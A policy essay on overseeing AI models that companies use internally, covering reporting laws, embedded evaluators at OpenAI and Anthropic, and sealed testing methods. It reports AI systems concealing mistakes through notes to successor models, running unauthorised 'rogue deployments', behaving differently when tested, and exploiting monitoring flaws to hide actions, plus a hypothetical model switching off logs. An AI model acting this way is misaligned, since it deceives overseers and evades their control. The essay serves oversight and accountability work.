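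| How officials learn who is covered | No registration | Registration every two years | The company notifies the Commission about each model with systemic risk |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European rules are stronger on theft. Under the Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and the theft of weights counts as one even if nobody is hurt and the model is still unreleased. The fines are also much larger. A 3% fine on revenue of $50 billion would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

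### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared these laws with a proposed federal bill and found three gaps that they share to different degrees.

One problem is that it's often unclear whether a law applies to a model that only staff use. In California and New York, the main concern is that nobody has defined "extensive" internal use. This gap may be narrower than it seems. In California's SB 53, "extensive" limits only the duty to review assessments before deciding to use a model internally. The duties to manage the risk from internal use and to send the state summaries of risk assessments cover internal use of any extent.

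The second gap is that the laws assume a product stays the same between inspections. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January and then changes every day through February, with more training, new tools and new tasks. By March it may be a very different model, but under SB 53 the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose, and each daily change looked minor.

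Suppose, for example, that a company finishes its assessment on 31 January, each daily update lets the model handle jobs 1% longer than the day before, and the company reassesses only after an update that adds 10%. No single update would trigger a reassessment, but after 28 updates, at the end of February, the model could handle jobs 1.32 times as long as in January (1.01^28). On 31 March, after 59 updates, it could handle jobs 1.80 times as long. The summary sent to the state that day could describe the January assessment accurately, but that assessment covered a much weaker model. If the company instead compared each version with the last one it had assessed, the tenth update would trigger a new assessment on 10 February, since 1.01^10 is about 1.105.

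The Code of Practice partly addresses this. A company must update its Model Report, without waiting for a set date, when changes such as new tools or much more computing power to run the model give it reasonable grounds to believe that its safety justification has been "materially undermined". But a company that looks at one small change at a time may never have such grounds. Companies also adapt internal models into variants for different jobs, and one assessment in January can't describe them all.

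The third gap is that officials don't know which internal models exist. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. Officials can demand documents about a model only if the law covers it, which depends on facts such as how much computing went into it. But they can't demand those facts until they have shown that the law covers the model. An undeclared model, one the company hasn't told the overseer about, stays outside this process until somebody leaks it or the company sells it.

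Officials can learn from New York's register which companies to ask, but not which models to ask about. The EU comes closer to solving this problem. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold, which can be well before training ends. The same doubts about scope make it unclear whether this duty covers a model the company never means to sell in Europe. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend from January 2027 whether to change the definitions of who is covered, considering among other things whether outsiders could verify them.

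This circularity is less of a problem with the best-known companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are known to train frontier models, so an official could ask them for a list of every model their staff use and the date each one entered use. SB 53 doesn't expressly give the Office of Emergency Services the power to ask, but that is a much smaller problem than not knowing whom to ask, and legislators could fix it with one sentence. The circularity is a serious problem when few people have heard of the company, or when nobody suspects the company of having such a project.

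### What has come of it so far

Very little is public after almost a year of SB 53. Large developers owe a summary every three months, so each should have sent three by the start of December 2026. The law keeps the summaries' contents secret, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't seem to have published even a count of them. Its first yearly report on incidents isn't due until January at the earliest. There is no public sign that California's attorney general has sought a fine under SB 53. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws.

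Outsiders cannot tell from this silence whether the companies are sending careful summaries that officials read closely or two pages of reassurance. A yearly statement of how many companies had filed, how many models the filings covered and how often the office had asked follow-up questions would reveal nothing useful to a thief.

In the meantime, most news of incidents comes from the companies themselves. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. California's 15-day limit would be an improvement if it applied to such breakouts.

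*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, defends the basic design. Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to manage the risks and then checks their claims. The report presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better laws. California has so far relied more on trust than on verification, and the report accepts that the state will need better testing and assessment, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research.

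### The federal duty that ended, and proposals to replace it

For a short time, the US government required companies to report on large AI models whether or not they intended to sell them. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report to the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations. They had to describe the training, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed to make the reports quarterly and to include plans for the following six months. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the department never finalized the proposal.

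Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a possible successor on the day Newsom signed SB 53. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, developers would have to give the Energy Department code, training data and even weights on request. The bill would also bar noncompliant companies from deploying models, but it defines deployment as letting a model out of the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could therefore break the law for years with an internal model and face no practical consequence. The bill would require more than officials need, since they can test a model without holding its weights.

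Several later proposals follow the old pattern of regulating products:

- A bipartisan House bill would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, set rules on documenting a model's data and testing before commercial deployment, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*. It would require openness over a system's whole life, but a model that never reaches customers would have no deadline.
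- In September 2026 senators put forward another measure that the FTC would enforce, this one on disclosure by certain AI companies, as Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported.
- A draft from two House members, one from each party, would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The rules on internal use in SB 53 and RAISE would be obvious candidates for removal, so whether the trade is a good one depends on whether the federal disclosures reach internal models.

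Proposals from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, show how the debate has moved toward internal use. In May 2026 the group wanted the government to screen the strongest models before public release and refuse contracts to companies that failed. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reports that the plan covered companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. The spending test would cover a company with no customers, which SB 53's revenue test doesn't. By October the group was proposing that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. That duty would apply to internal use regardless of when a model is released.

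The White House may act first. On 4 October Trump set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it until 1 February 2027 to make recommendations. Clayton has said that the task force is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). One of his examples was a set of 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted to the State Department during testing. Nobody was hurt, and SB 53 would almost certainly not have required a report of the incident.

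### Objections to reporting

Kwon and Casper accept that rules drawn too broadly could burden ordinary research, since a company can't write a risk assessment every time somebody tries out a new tool. This objection is weak at present, because summarizing existing assessments each quarter is a small job for a firm with more than $500 million in revenue, and one text could serve both California and New York. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incidents. The objection would be stronger against the continuous logs and inspections that Kwon and Casper discuss as a remedy for constant change. They reply that companies already take these precautions for models they sell, and should do the same for comparable models they use in house.

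Government agencies sometimes fail to protect companies' secrets. In 2016 hackers broke into the system that companies use to file reports with the US securities regulator, and traders made at least $4.1 million from unpublished earnings news. This risk is another reason to keep methods out of the reports. Officials can read anything more sensitive than a summary at the company, much as nuclear inspectors work on site.

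The objection I find hardest to answer is that governments may lack the expertise to assess these reports. An emergency office can't easily judge whether a company's account of its own model is sound, and SB 53 sends it a summary without the underlying data. Companies can also outbid any state agency for the few people who could judge. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI. Kwon and Casper propose giving officials the test data and methods as well as the summary, and building up the government's capacity to assess them, as banking and drug regulators have done, but building that capacity takes years.

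A quicker way is to have outside auditors do the checking. SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits. SB 53 requires companies only to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, and a company could comply by describing very little. Illinois went further in 2026 with the first US law to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), and some members of Congress want independent security audits of the most powerful models. An auditor can supply skills that a state office lacks. But if the company pays the auditor and chooses what the auditor sees, officials will get a second opinion based on much the same evidence.

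## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

An auditor who reads only what a company sends will tend to repeat the company's own view. For this reason, several AI companies agreed in 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with access to its internal systems and staff. How much these evaluators can tell the public depends on what the company shows them and lets them publish, and so far the companies have largely controlled both.

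### Why a test before release comes too late

Outside testers have often received only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 before its announcement. A tester given the same time with Mythos Preview would have started after Anthropic's staff had used the model for three weeks. If a company never releases a model, this kind of test may never happen.

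OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that METR, Apollo Research and others had tested early checkpoints (copies saved during training) of its o3 model as well as the versions it was preparing to launch. But testers who send questions to a copy of a model, however early, learn little about what the company does with it.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo, 2026) lists three weaknesses of final tests. Some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, for example if a model starts running copies of itself without permission or tampers with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend as much on the company as on the model, including whether the company's monitors cover every copy and what staff do after a warning. Models can also sometimes tell when they are being tested. Apollo's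 earlier work with OpenAI showed that they may then behave differently, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

An embedded evaluator can avoid the last problem by reading records of real work, where there is no test for the model to notice. Training records are also useful. UA.News reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had written notes during training telling later versions of itself to conceal mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. A tester who received only the finished model might never have seen those notes. Similarly, Apollo says no final test could have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

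### METR's frontier risk report

In May 2026 METR published a study of what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies that built them. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra led the work, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic took part. *Landmark new METR report*, by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice and runs a podcast on AI risk, calls it the first systematic study of its kind. Some of the evidence came from David Rein, who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in an early version of embedded evaluation.

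METR concluded that AI models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments". A rogue deployment is a group of AI agents running inside a company without its permission. In this case, the agents would be pursuing their own goals, such as getting more computing power.

The conclusion is about what models could do on a "minimal" scale. A few unauthorised agents are far from a large group that could keep running after staff started looking for it. A model's motives are also harder to establish than its abilities, because researchers have to infer its goals from its behaviour. Still, METR found the same weakness at four companies with different security teams, so one company's carelessness can't explain it. Customers could not have found it by testing the products, since it lay partly in how the companies ran their own agents.

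The study depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation, so a company that expected poor results could have declined to take part. The four that joined had reason to think their rivals would look no better.

### From a pledge to an accord

In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. On 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give independent evaluators "employee-like access". He was under some pressure because details of the Hugging Face attack had recently come out.

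Later that month the two companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted soon afterwards that the companies still had considerable control over what outsiders could see, which risks they investigated and what reached the public.

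The Accord requires less than Altman promised, because a company can hire an external auditor to check its safety controls without giving that auditor anything like an employee's view. When OpenAI announced its evaluators on 16 November, it said the work supported its commitments under the Accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noted that the announcement left out Altman's pledge and took this as a sign that the company was walking it back. He was still glad that OpenAI had brought in credible groups without being forced to.

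### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic says its embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so that they can watch training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. It named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work, which Anthropic pays for directly. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, and accepts that nobody has yet settled the standards for access, reporting and funding.

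METR's agreement with Anthropic covers six METR staff and has three tiers of access. It does not give access to model architecture, customer data or privileged material. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can make redactions on narrow grounds, which METR can dispute in public.

Withholding the architecture hinders METR little, but the redactions matter more. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment show that even a narrow right to redact can remove the best evidence if that evidence is about methods. Readers know about the loss only because METR was free to disclose it.

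Anthropic has also begun leaving 14 days between finishing a frontier model and using it for research, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Two weeks isn't long, but an evaluator who finds something alarming early can now report it before the model is in use across the company.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI signed agreements with four groups that study how AI models behave or work internally. The groups' tasks and terms differ a lot.

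| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, some unreleased, with training data and records of flagged behaviour | OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview and can withhold some information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second assessment, of monitoring, agreed in outline | Copies of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records; METR sets its own priorities within the run | Covers less than METR had proposed in October |
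| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task as intended) | Six weeks; a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw reasoning | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems, by its own description | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

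Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

Apollo's task is the most ambitious of the four. It is to assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert human control, that tough tests don't elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo had recommended this method in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Checking a stated claim gives a clear result, and a company can't easily redefine the question afterwards. But evaluators may miss a danger that none of the claims describes. METR can choose what it looks for, which should help, though only within one training run.

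Checking the claim about internal use requires the most access, because the claim is that something has never happened. Suppose Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts of internal use and found no attempt at subversion. It could then be about 95% confident that attempts occur in fewer than one session in 1,000, since at that rate the chance of finding none would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. If the company's staff and agents ran a million sessions a day, there could still be almost 1,000 attempts a day. To be confident that the rate is lower, Apollo would need many more transcripts, or some way of knowing which to read.

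OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but may interview only those OpenAI has authorised. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). This rule might well discourage employees from sharing unfavourable information.

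Apollo still can't publish a claim solely on the word of an approved employee. It needs either an attestation, which is OpenAI's formal confirmation that the statement is true, or its own proof. There is a fair argument for this rule, as Sutskever's secondhand memo about Altman showed. One employee can be mistaken, and an attestation makes the company answerable if the statement turns out to be false. But the rule also lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo must find its own proof of an embarrassing fact. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

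### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to have real permission to talk to employees. None of the four could read Slack, the messaging tool where staff discuss their work. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's tweet about employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak had been the technical contact for outside evaluators after the Hugging Face attack, so he knew what they had needed, but he also had a grievance.

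Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what evaluators examine. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Its strongest evidence is a footnote in which OpenAI admitted that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had written in October that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

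OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can use a set process to get official statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Transluce, one of the four, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access went beyond what outside evaluators generally get but was "not comparable" to an employee's. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the access they describe doesn't match what Altman promised.

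In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, joined the argument, writing that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that is right, Apollo could say something about whether that part of training rewarded subversion, but hardly anything about whether models had attempted it during internal use. Nightingale had already predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

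Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give, and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during the talks. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said that the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has named a request that OpenAI refused.

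The two accounts may describe the same offer. Access to the largest reinforcement learning run provides a great deal of material, though it covers only one part of one model's training. OpenAI had said that Apollo would work in two stages and had specified its access only for the first, so Chen may expect the rest to follow. But Apollo has only four months. If the second stage starts late, Apollo could have little time to examine internal use, which outsiders have the fewest other ways to study.

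### One finding under each set of terms

Suppose an evaluator reads records of how staff use Heron, the fictional unreleased model, and finds nine sessions in which Heron switched off a log before running a command. An engineer tells the evaluator that staff noticed two of the nine and let Heron continue. The table shows what the public would probably read under each agreement.

| Agreement | Published text |
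|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The nine sessions and METR's judgement of them, perhaps without details of how the log works. If Anthropic cut more than that, METR could object in public. |
| Apollo at OpenAI | That the model evaded logging during internal use, perhaps without the transcripts. The staff's reaction would appear only if OpenAI attested to it or Apollo found it in the records. Otherwise Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined. |
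| Transluce at OpenAI | Nothing about Heron, because it is an internal-only model. |

Transluce would give the complete finding to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee would learn of it directly and know more than any director did in 2023. It might still not act, and the public couldn't ask it to, because they wouldn't know about the finding.

The restriction on Transluce weakens oversight of internal models the most. OpenAI lets Transluce examine at least one of them, including its raw reasoning, but Transluce can publish results only for models already on sale, which other researchers can test for themselves. If OpenAI released Heron a year later, Transluce might be able to publish then, but people would have been running the risk for a year without knowing it. OpenAI could protect its methods with a looser restriction, for instance by letting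 Transluce report that "an internal model" had evaded a log, without naming the model or giving a score.

Anthropic's terms look better in this example partly because the nine sessions concern a model's behaviour. Rivals would gain little from this information, so narrow grounds for redaction wouldn't cover it. A finding about why Heron learns faster than its predecessors would probably lose most of its evidence to redaction under either company's terms, as METR's findings about Anthropic's speed-up did.

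### Saying what is missing

Redactions do less harm when readers know about them. In an invented example of 100 assessments, evaluators find a serious problem in 20. The companies remove the problem from ten of those 20 reports, and they remove harmless trade secrets from 20 of the other 80.

In a hypothetical set of 90 reports that show no serious problem, 30 have redactions, and ten of those 30 hide a problem. If evaluators can't mention redactions, readers can't tell the reports apart and must assume that each has an 11% chance of being wrong. If evaluators can say that something is missing, readers can trust the 60 complete reports and limit their doubt to the other 30. If evaluators can also say whether a redaction changed their conclusions, readers can identify the ten, even though the companies keep the same information secret in all three cases.

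Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to them as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce has a similar right. It will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can also say publicly if redactions meaningfully changed those conclusions. METR set a precedent in March, when it read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work. In its published review, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope.

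The December dispute shows a second use of the right. A company that narrows an evaluator's access has to expect the evaluator to say so publicly. Chen was annoyed that Meinke spoke out during negotiations, and a company is entitled to some privacy while it works out terms. But without Meinke's post, outsiders would have learned of the disagreement months later from Apollo's report, if at all. They still can't judge whether Apollo or OpenAI is being reasonable, because neither side gave an example of a refused request.

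OpenAI's publication terms have improved since the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story published by The Straits Times in October, reported that OpenAI could redact the summary and that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The evaluators said they expected more transparency next time. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

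### Trade secrets, money and the choice of evaluator

Reuters also reported that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. To guard against this in the July pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out OpenAI's newer protocols, which include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

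A handful of evaluators adds little to the ordinary risk of leaks from staff, but evaluators who visit several companies could carry ideas from one to another. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its evaluators could notice that one company has solved a problem the other is stuck on. A question they ask at OpenAI might then unintentionally suggest an idea from Anthropic. Using separate teams would help, but few people can do this work, and evaluators are more useful when they can compare companies.

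Evaluators also need protection from the companies, since a group that depends on a company's money or goodwill has reasons to be lenient. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, devices and office space. Each Transluce employee who takes part still needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI says it screens them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those grounds are reasonable, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a refusal was really based on one of them.

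Accenture's position at Anthropic is more awkward. The two companies already run a joint business group, announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Tom's Guide mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture could still do careful work, and it has far more staff than any nonprofit. But if its report is favourable, readers will wonder whether the joint business influenced it.

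Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire is evidently not desperate to please OpenAI. But Mowshowitz thinks that its assignment looks much like contract work, and OpenAI says that the main readers will be its own researchers. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a poor substitute for an outside check, and counting Goodfire as one of four assessors makes the programme look larger than it is.

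### How far the bank examiner comparison goes

People who want outside evaluators inside AI companies often cite bank supervision as a model. In the United States, federal examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) are permanently stationed at the largest banks.

Apollo has more researchers at OpenAI, relative to the company's size, than the OCC had examiners at JPMorgan Chase. In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank, which employed roughly 260,000 people, or one examiner for every 4,000. Apollo has six researchers at OpenAI, which has several thousand employees. But bank examiners stay for years and learn how a bank works, while Apollo leaves after four months and Transluce after six weeks. Headcount is also a poor measure of how much work there is to oversee at a company where AI agents do much of it. When outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face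 attack, three of them had a total of six days on site. The researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

The two differ much more clearly in legal power. An OCC examiner can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Obstructing an examination is a crime, and the agency can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. An embedded evaluator can make requests and complain if the company refuses them. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, but both belong to OpenAI or to the foundation that controls it.

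Banks also pay for their own supervision, since the OCC is funded by fees it charges them. So taking money from the examined company doesn't have to compromise an examination, provided the company can't choose its examiner. Banks have sometimes managed to choose. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form to come under a different federal agency, which had a reputation for being easier. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress abolished the agency in 2010. AI companies choose their evaluators openly and agree on terms with each one separately.

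Even bank examiners miss problems or fail to get them fixed. JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades made in London, and Senate investigators found that the bank's reports to the OCC had left out relevant figures that examiners were entitled to see. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory findings still open, so its examiners knew of problems but did too little about them. An AI regulator with the same powers could fail in both ways, and would have much less experience.

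Embedded evaluators can publish more than bank examiners can. A bank examiner's findings are confidential by law, and depositors almost never learn how examiners rated their bank. METR could publish both its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up and the fact that the company had cut evidence for it. Officials with a right of entry and independent groups with a right to publish would therefore work better together than either would alone. An evaluator with a legal right of access could also be blunter about what it found.

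The companies can still decide when an outside evaluator's visit ends, and changing that would take legislation. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reported in early December that Amodei had set out, in a second essay, five things he thinks AI laws need to include. Illinois already requires third-party safety audits, but Congress has passed no such requirement.

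## Testing a model without revealing its weights or methods

Companies worry that embedded evaluators might carry their methods to a rival. Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that has read them can train a model to answer them. In an ordinary outside test, the evaluator sends questions over the internet to a model on the company's computers. The weights never leave the company, but the company can read the questions. The evaluator also can't tell whether the answers came from the model staff use, a weaker one, or the same one with extra filters.

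*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing of private models needs to protect both sides' privacy. With existing tools, a computer can run the evaluator's questions on the company's model, release only the score, and produce evidence that it used the agreed model and questions. But these tools are much better at keeping secrets than at finding a model that the company has left out of testing.

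### The five parts of structured transparency

Structured transparency means arrangements that let a party learn one agreed result and nothing else about the data or model behind it. The idea is older than computers. A secret ballot gives a town the result without revealing anyone's vote, and a sniffer dog can show that a bag holds no bomb without showing what else is in it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) divides it into five parts and illustrates them with a letter. The last column applies them to Heron, the invented unreleased model.

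| Part | What it guarantees | In a letter | In a test of Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Whoever processes the information can't read it | The envelope | The evaluator never sees the weights, and the company never sees the questions |
| Output privacy | Whoever gets the result can't work back to what lies behind it | The writer leaves out private details | Nobody can rebuild Heron from its score |
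| Input verification | The information comes from the right source | The signature | The weights match a fingerprint that the company gave the evaluator earlier |
| Output verification | Nobody has tampered with the processing | The wax seal | The score comes from the agreed test program |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the agreed use alone | A safe that only the recipient can open | Both sides must approve any change to the test |

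Privacy and verification often conflict. A woman who proves her age at a bar with a driving licence also reveals her name and address, because the doorman wouldn't trust a date of birth cut out of the licence. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. The usual solution is an inspector who sees everything and reports only the relevant fact, but then somebody has to watch the inspector. That worry mostly disappears if the inspector never holds the secrets. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) points out that small organisations could then audit information they can't access. A nonprofit with ten employees could test a model without needing the security to protect it from foreign spies.

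### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that runs a program in isolation and encrypts its memory, so even the computer's owner can't look inside. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. Changing a single character of a file changes its hash completely, and no one can reconstruct the file from its hash.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, in a form that nobody is supposed to be able to extract.
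2. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of the software in it.
3. The enclave creates two more keys. Anyone can use the public one to encrypt a message, but only the private one, which never leaves the enclave, can decrypt it.
4. The chip signs a statement that contains the software's hash and the public key. This statement is a hardware attestation.
5. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, and the hash against the program she has read and approved. If both match, she encrypts her data with the public key and sends it.

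Hardware attestation comes from a chip, unlike the company attestation that OpenAI may give Apollo, which comes from an executive. Hardware attestation shows that a genuine chip ran a particular program on particular data, but not that the program was a good test.

The outsider still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody has broken the chip's security. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) lists several published attacks. In one, called BadRAM, researchers with brief access to a server used about $10 of equipment to make a memory module misreport its size, which let them bypass the protection on AMD's chips. AMD then issued a fix. Such attacks matter because whoever houses the computer has physical access to it. The company under test could use that access to try to get the evaluator's questions, or, if the evaluator houses the computer, the evaluator could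 try to get the company's weights.

Outsiders also can't inspect everything they are trusting. CENSUS, a security firm, tested the technology on rented cloud machines and found that isolation and attestation worked as intended. But customers received the hash of some built-in software without its source code, so they could check that it hadn't changed but not what it did. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs parts of the design that NVIDIA, which makes most AI chips, had hardly documented. Even an open system takes a lot of checking. When NCC Group (2025), another security firm, reviewed a Google service that runs AI models on private data, ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it. The same work would take six evaluators more than three working weeks.

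Confidential computing slows calculations only slightly on suitable chips. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured hardly any slowdown inside NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). Most of the delay came from moving data between the GPUs and the main processor.

AI companies have their own reasons to buy this equipment. Anthropic has described enclaves as part of its defence against theft of its weights and as a way to prove that customers' data stays private. A company that already ran its internal models in enclaves would have most of what it needs for a sealed test.

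### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind woman has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her, and a friend claims that they differ. She hides them behind her back, swaps them or not, and shows them again, and he says whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same, he could only guess, and his chance of 20 right answers in a row would be about one in a million. Twenty right answers would therefore convince her that the balls differ, though she still wouldn't know which one is red.

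For a test score, the procedure is roughly this:

1. The company publishes a hash of the model's weights, which commits it to that model.
2. It runs the questions through the model and records every step of the calculation.
3. Software translates the record into equations that all hold only if every step is right, and encodes them so that one false step would spoil most of the places where a checker might look.
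4. A fixed formula picks a few of those places, so the company can't choose them, and the software reveals just enough about each to show that the equations hold, without exposing the weights.
5. Anyone can check the finished proof, usually much faster than rerunning the calculation.

Zero-knowledge proofs rely on the mathematics and on the software having no serious bugs, and in some versions on the participants having destroyed a secret number from the initial setup. They don't require anyone to trust a chip manufacturer.

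In 2024 two groups showed that a company could prove an AI model's test scores without revealing its weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proved the scores of several real models with private weights, using a kind of proof that is short and quick to check. But the test questions were public, so a company could have trained its model on them and then given a valid proof of a misleading score.

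*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes a system called ZkAudit. The company publishes hashes of its training data and its weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An outsider can then ask a question about either, such as how many of the documents came from a certain website, and get an answer with a proof. The system reveals the model's architecture, which frontier companies treat as a trade secret. It also doesn't detect poisoned data, which someone has altered to corrupt the model.

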